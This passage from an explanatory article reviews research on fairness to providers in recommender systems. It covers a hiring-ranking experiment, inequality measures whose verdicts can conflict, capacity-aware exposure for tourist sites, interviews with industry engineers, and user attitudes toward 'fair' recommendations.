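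The algorithm's effect also depended on the candidates' records. When the women had completed far fewer jobs than the men, it raised their share of all choices for moving jobs only from 16.5 to 18.4 per cent. When the records were similar, it raised the share from 11.9 to 21.6 per cent. Some bias remained. Sühr and colleagues swapped the genders, so that three men with the same records competed against seven women. With the fairness algorithm, the three men got 30.9 per cent of the choices for moving jobs, compared with 28.5 per cent for the three women in the original lists.

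This experiment supports the link between exposure and behaviour, but it probably overstates the effect in ordinary use. The researchers chose lists that had most of the women near the bottom. They also told participants that the ranking was based on full résumés that participants could not see, which gave them a reason to trust it. The participants were not hiring for real jobs.

Some participants acted on their own ideas of fairness. A few picked candidates from the bottom of the list to give inexperienced people a chance, and some knowingly favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another. A platform that adjusts its ranking may therefore duplicate or cancel out corrections that users already make.

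Most research on remedies does not measure the harms themselves. Greenwood, Seputis and their colleagues measured exposure and estimated relevance, but did not survey users about stereotypes or politics, or track which sellers closed. Even the hiring experiment did not measure beliefs, and a participant who picks a woman because she is ranked third may still think of moving furniture as men's work.

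### How a fairness rule can backfire

A rule that ignores quality can promote poor items, as the equal minimum did in the three-creator example. If the newcomer's item in the ten-item list is worth 0.20 instead of 0.55, the swap lowers the list's value by 5.7 per cent. A minimum for each account would also reward a seller for opening ten accounts.

The choice of measure can change which remedy looks best. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, used a family of inequality measures from economics to compare eight fairness methods. Two members of the family are

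$$G_0=\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \ln\frac{\bar e}{e_j},\qquad G_2=\frac{1}{2M}\sum_j\left[\left(\frac{e_j}{\bar e}\right)^2-1\right]$$

where *M* is the number of providers, $e_j$ is the average exposure per item of provider *j*, and $\bar e$ is the mean of these averages. Both measures are 0 when all providers are equal. $G_0$ reacts most to providers with very little exposure, and $G_2$ to providers with a great deal.

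Suppose one method splits 100 units of exposure among four providers as 1, 33, 33 and 33, while another splits them as 14, 14, 14 and 58. The second method looks fairer on $G_0$ (0.22 versus 0.60 for the first), but the first looks fairer on $G_2$ (0.15 versus 0.29 for the second). Someone who wants to save struggling newcomers should give more weight to $G_0$, and someone who fears a dominant seller, to $G_2$.

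Li and colleagues found such reversals in data on beer reviews and computer games. In one test with video games, a method slightly improved the Gini coefficient, from 0.918 to 0.894, but raised $G_0$ from 9.5 to 13.2, so the providers with the least exposure probably did worse. However, $G_0$ is sensitive to how researchers treat providers with no exposure.

Results also varied between markets when each method could reduce the recommender's accuracy by about a tenth. The method from *CPFair* cut the Gini coefficient from 0.87 to 0.54 on the games platform Steam, but only from 0.97 to 0.92 on the beer site.

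A fairness rule can also help the wrong providers. When Li and colleagues grouped breweries by the number of beers they sold, most of the inequality was within the groups, because some small breweries had far more exposure than others. Giving small breweries a larger total share of exposure could benefit only those already doing well. Differences between groups often mattered more when providers were grouped by past demand per item, especially on Steam. The researchers had already merged 614 breweries with few beers into one artificial provider, so their results can't show what happened to each of those breweries.

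Exposure does little for a local business if the people who see it can't visit. *Give the Long-tail More SPACE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "fake exposure". Suppose a rule recommends a museum to 20 of 100 tourists without cars, and they can't reach it. The museum gains no visitors, and the 20 tourists get a useless recommendation. A museum can also get too much exposure. If it has 30 tickets a day and the system sends it 300 people in one day, 270 of them can't get in.

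Zhang and colleagues add artificial users to the training data. They group real users by their tastes and by when and where they travel, then set a limit for each less popular place, for example from its busiest past day, and create artificial visitors who resemble the groups most likely to go there. They tested this with five recommenders on three sets of past visits, including data from New York and Tokyo. Their fairness measures improved on average in all 15 combinations, and accuracy improved in 13. But the tests used only past data, so they don't show that any place gained a real customer. The researchers also counted the less popular 80 per cent of places as neglected, which must include many that were doing well enough.

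More exposure can even hurt the provider. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fairer systems could expose creators to harassment from people outside their intended audience.

### Why companies seldom use these methods

Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who built recommenders at seven large technology companies. All of them said they spent 10 per cent or less of their time on fairness. Most were neutral about having more time for it, and one explained that work on the company's "important" metrics had more impact.

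The interviewees also struggled to decide what fairness meant where no law or company rule defined it. Published methods usually handle a few groups, whereas these systems had thousands, many with very little data. Teams often could not reuse their own earlier measures because nobody had documented them, and they typically invented more than five new ones per project. Testing was also difficult because teams couldn't tell from old data how users would react to a new ranking. They were wary of applying published remedies to a running system, and one interviewee said, "If the model performance drops a lot, it is a disaster."

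Every company had a fairness team, but it usually got involved only after a system was live, and most interviewees could choose whether to follow its advice. Legal teams got involved earlier and gave clear instructions, and the engineers liked working with them. This suggests that a definite rule from the law or from management would lead to more change than another algorithm. LinkedIn had such a rule, as well as customers who wanted to find diverse candidates.

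The interviews covered few people and took place in 2022, so practice may have changed since. Yan and colleagues also spoke only to technical staff, who may not know what managers had considered and rejected.

### What users think

Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 students at an American university for *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*. Very few had considered whether recommendations were fair to providers. After a short discussion, many said this mattered to them, perhaps partly because the interviewers had brought it up.

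Several students feared manipulation. They did not want a platform to replace their personal recommendations with "fair" ones without telling them, and they wanted to choose between the two. Most wanted the platform to explain its fairness goals. When Sonboli and colleagues used the lending site Kiva as an example, many asked why borrowers in some regions got too little funding and what good a loan there would do.

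Users who approve of fairer recommendations in an interview may not prefer them in practice. Yan and colleagues cite studies in which users often preferred gender-biased recommendations to corrected ones, even when they knew about the bias. Making fairness optional would respect users' wishes, but providers would gain little if few people switched it on.

Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, study platforms where users can choose among several companies' algorithms. In their earlier simulations, a general recommender competed with one that specialised in a niche, and niche providers did better with little loss to anyone else. The 2026 study also considers whether users can take their data with them when they switch, and finds that the effect of this on users depends on the algorithm.

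In these simulations, users switch when their own recommendations are poor, not out of concern for providers. The arrangement could therefore help a maker of romance films whose audience the main recommender serves badly, but it would do much less for a new seller of phone chargers whose potential customers are already satisfied with established brands.
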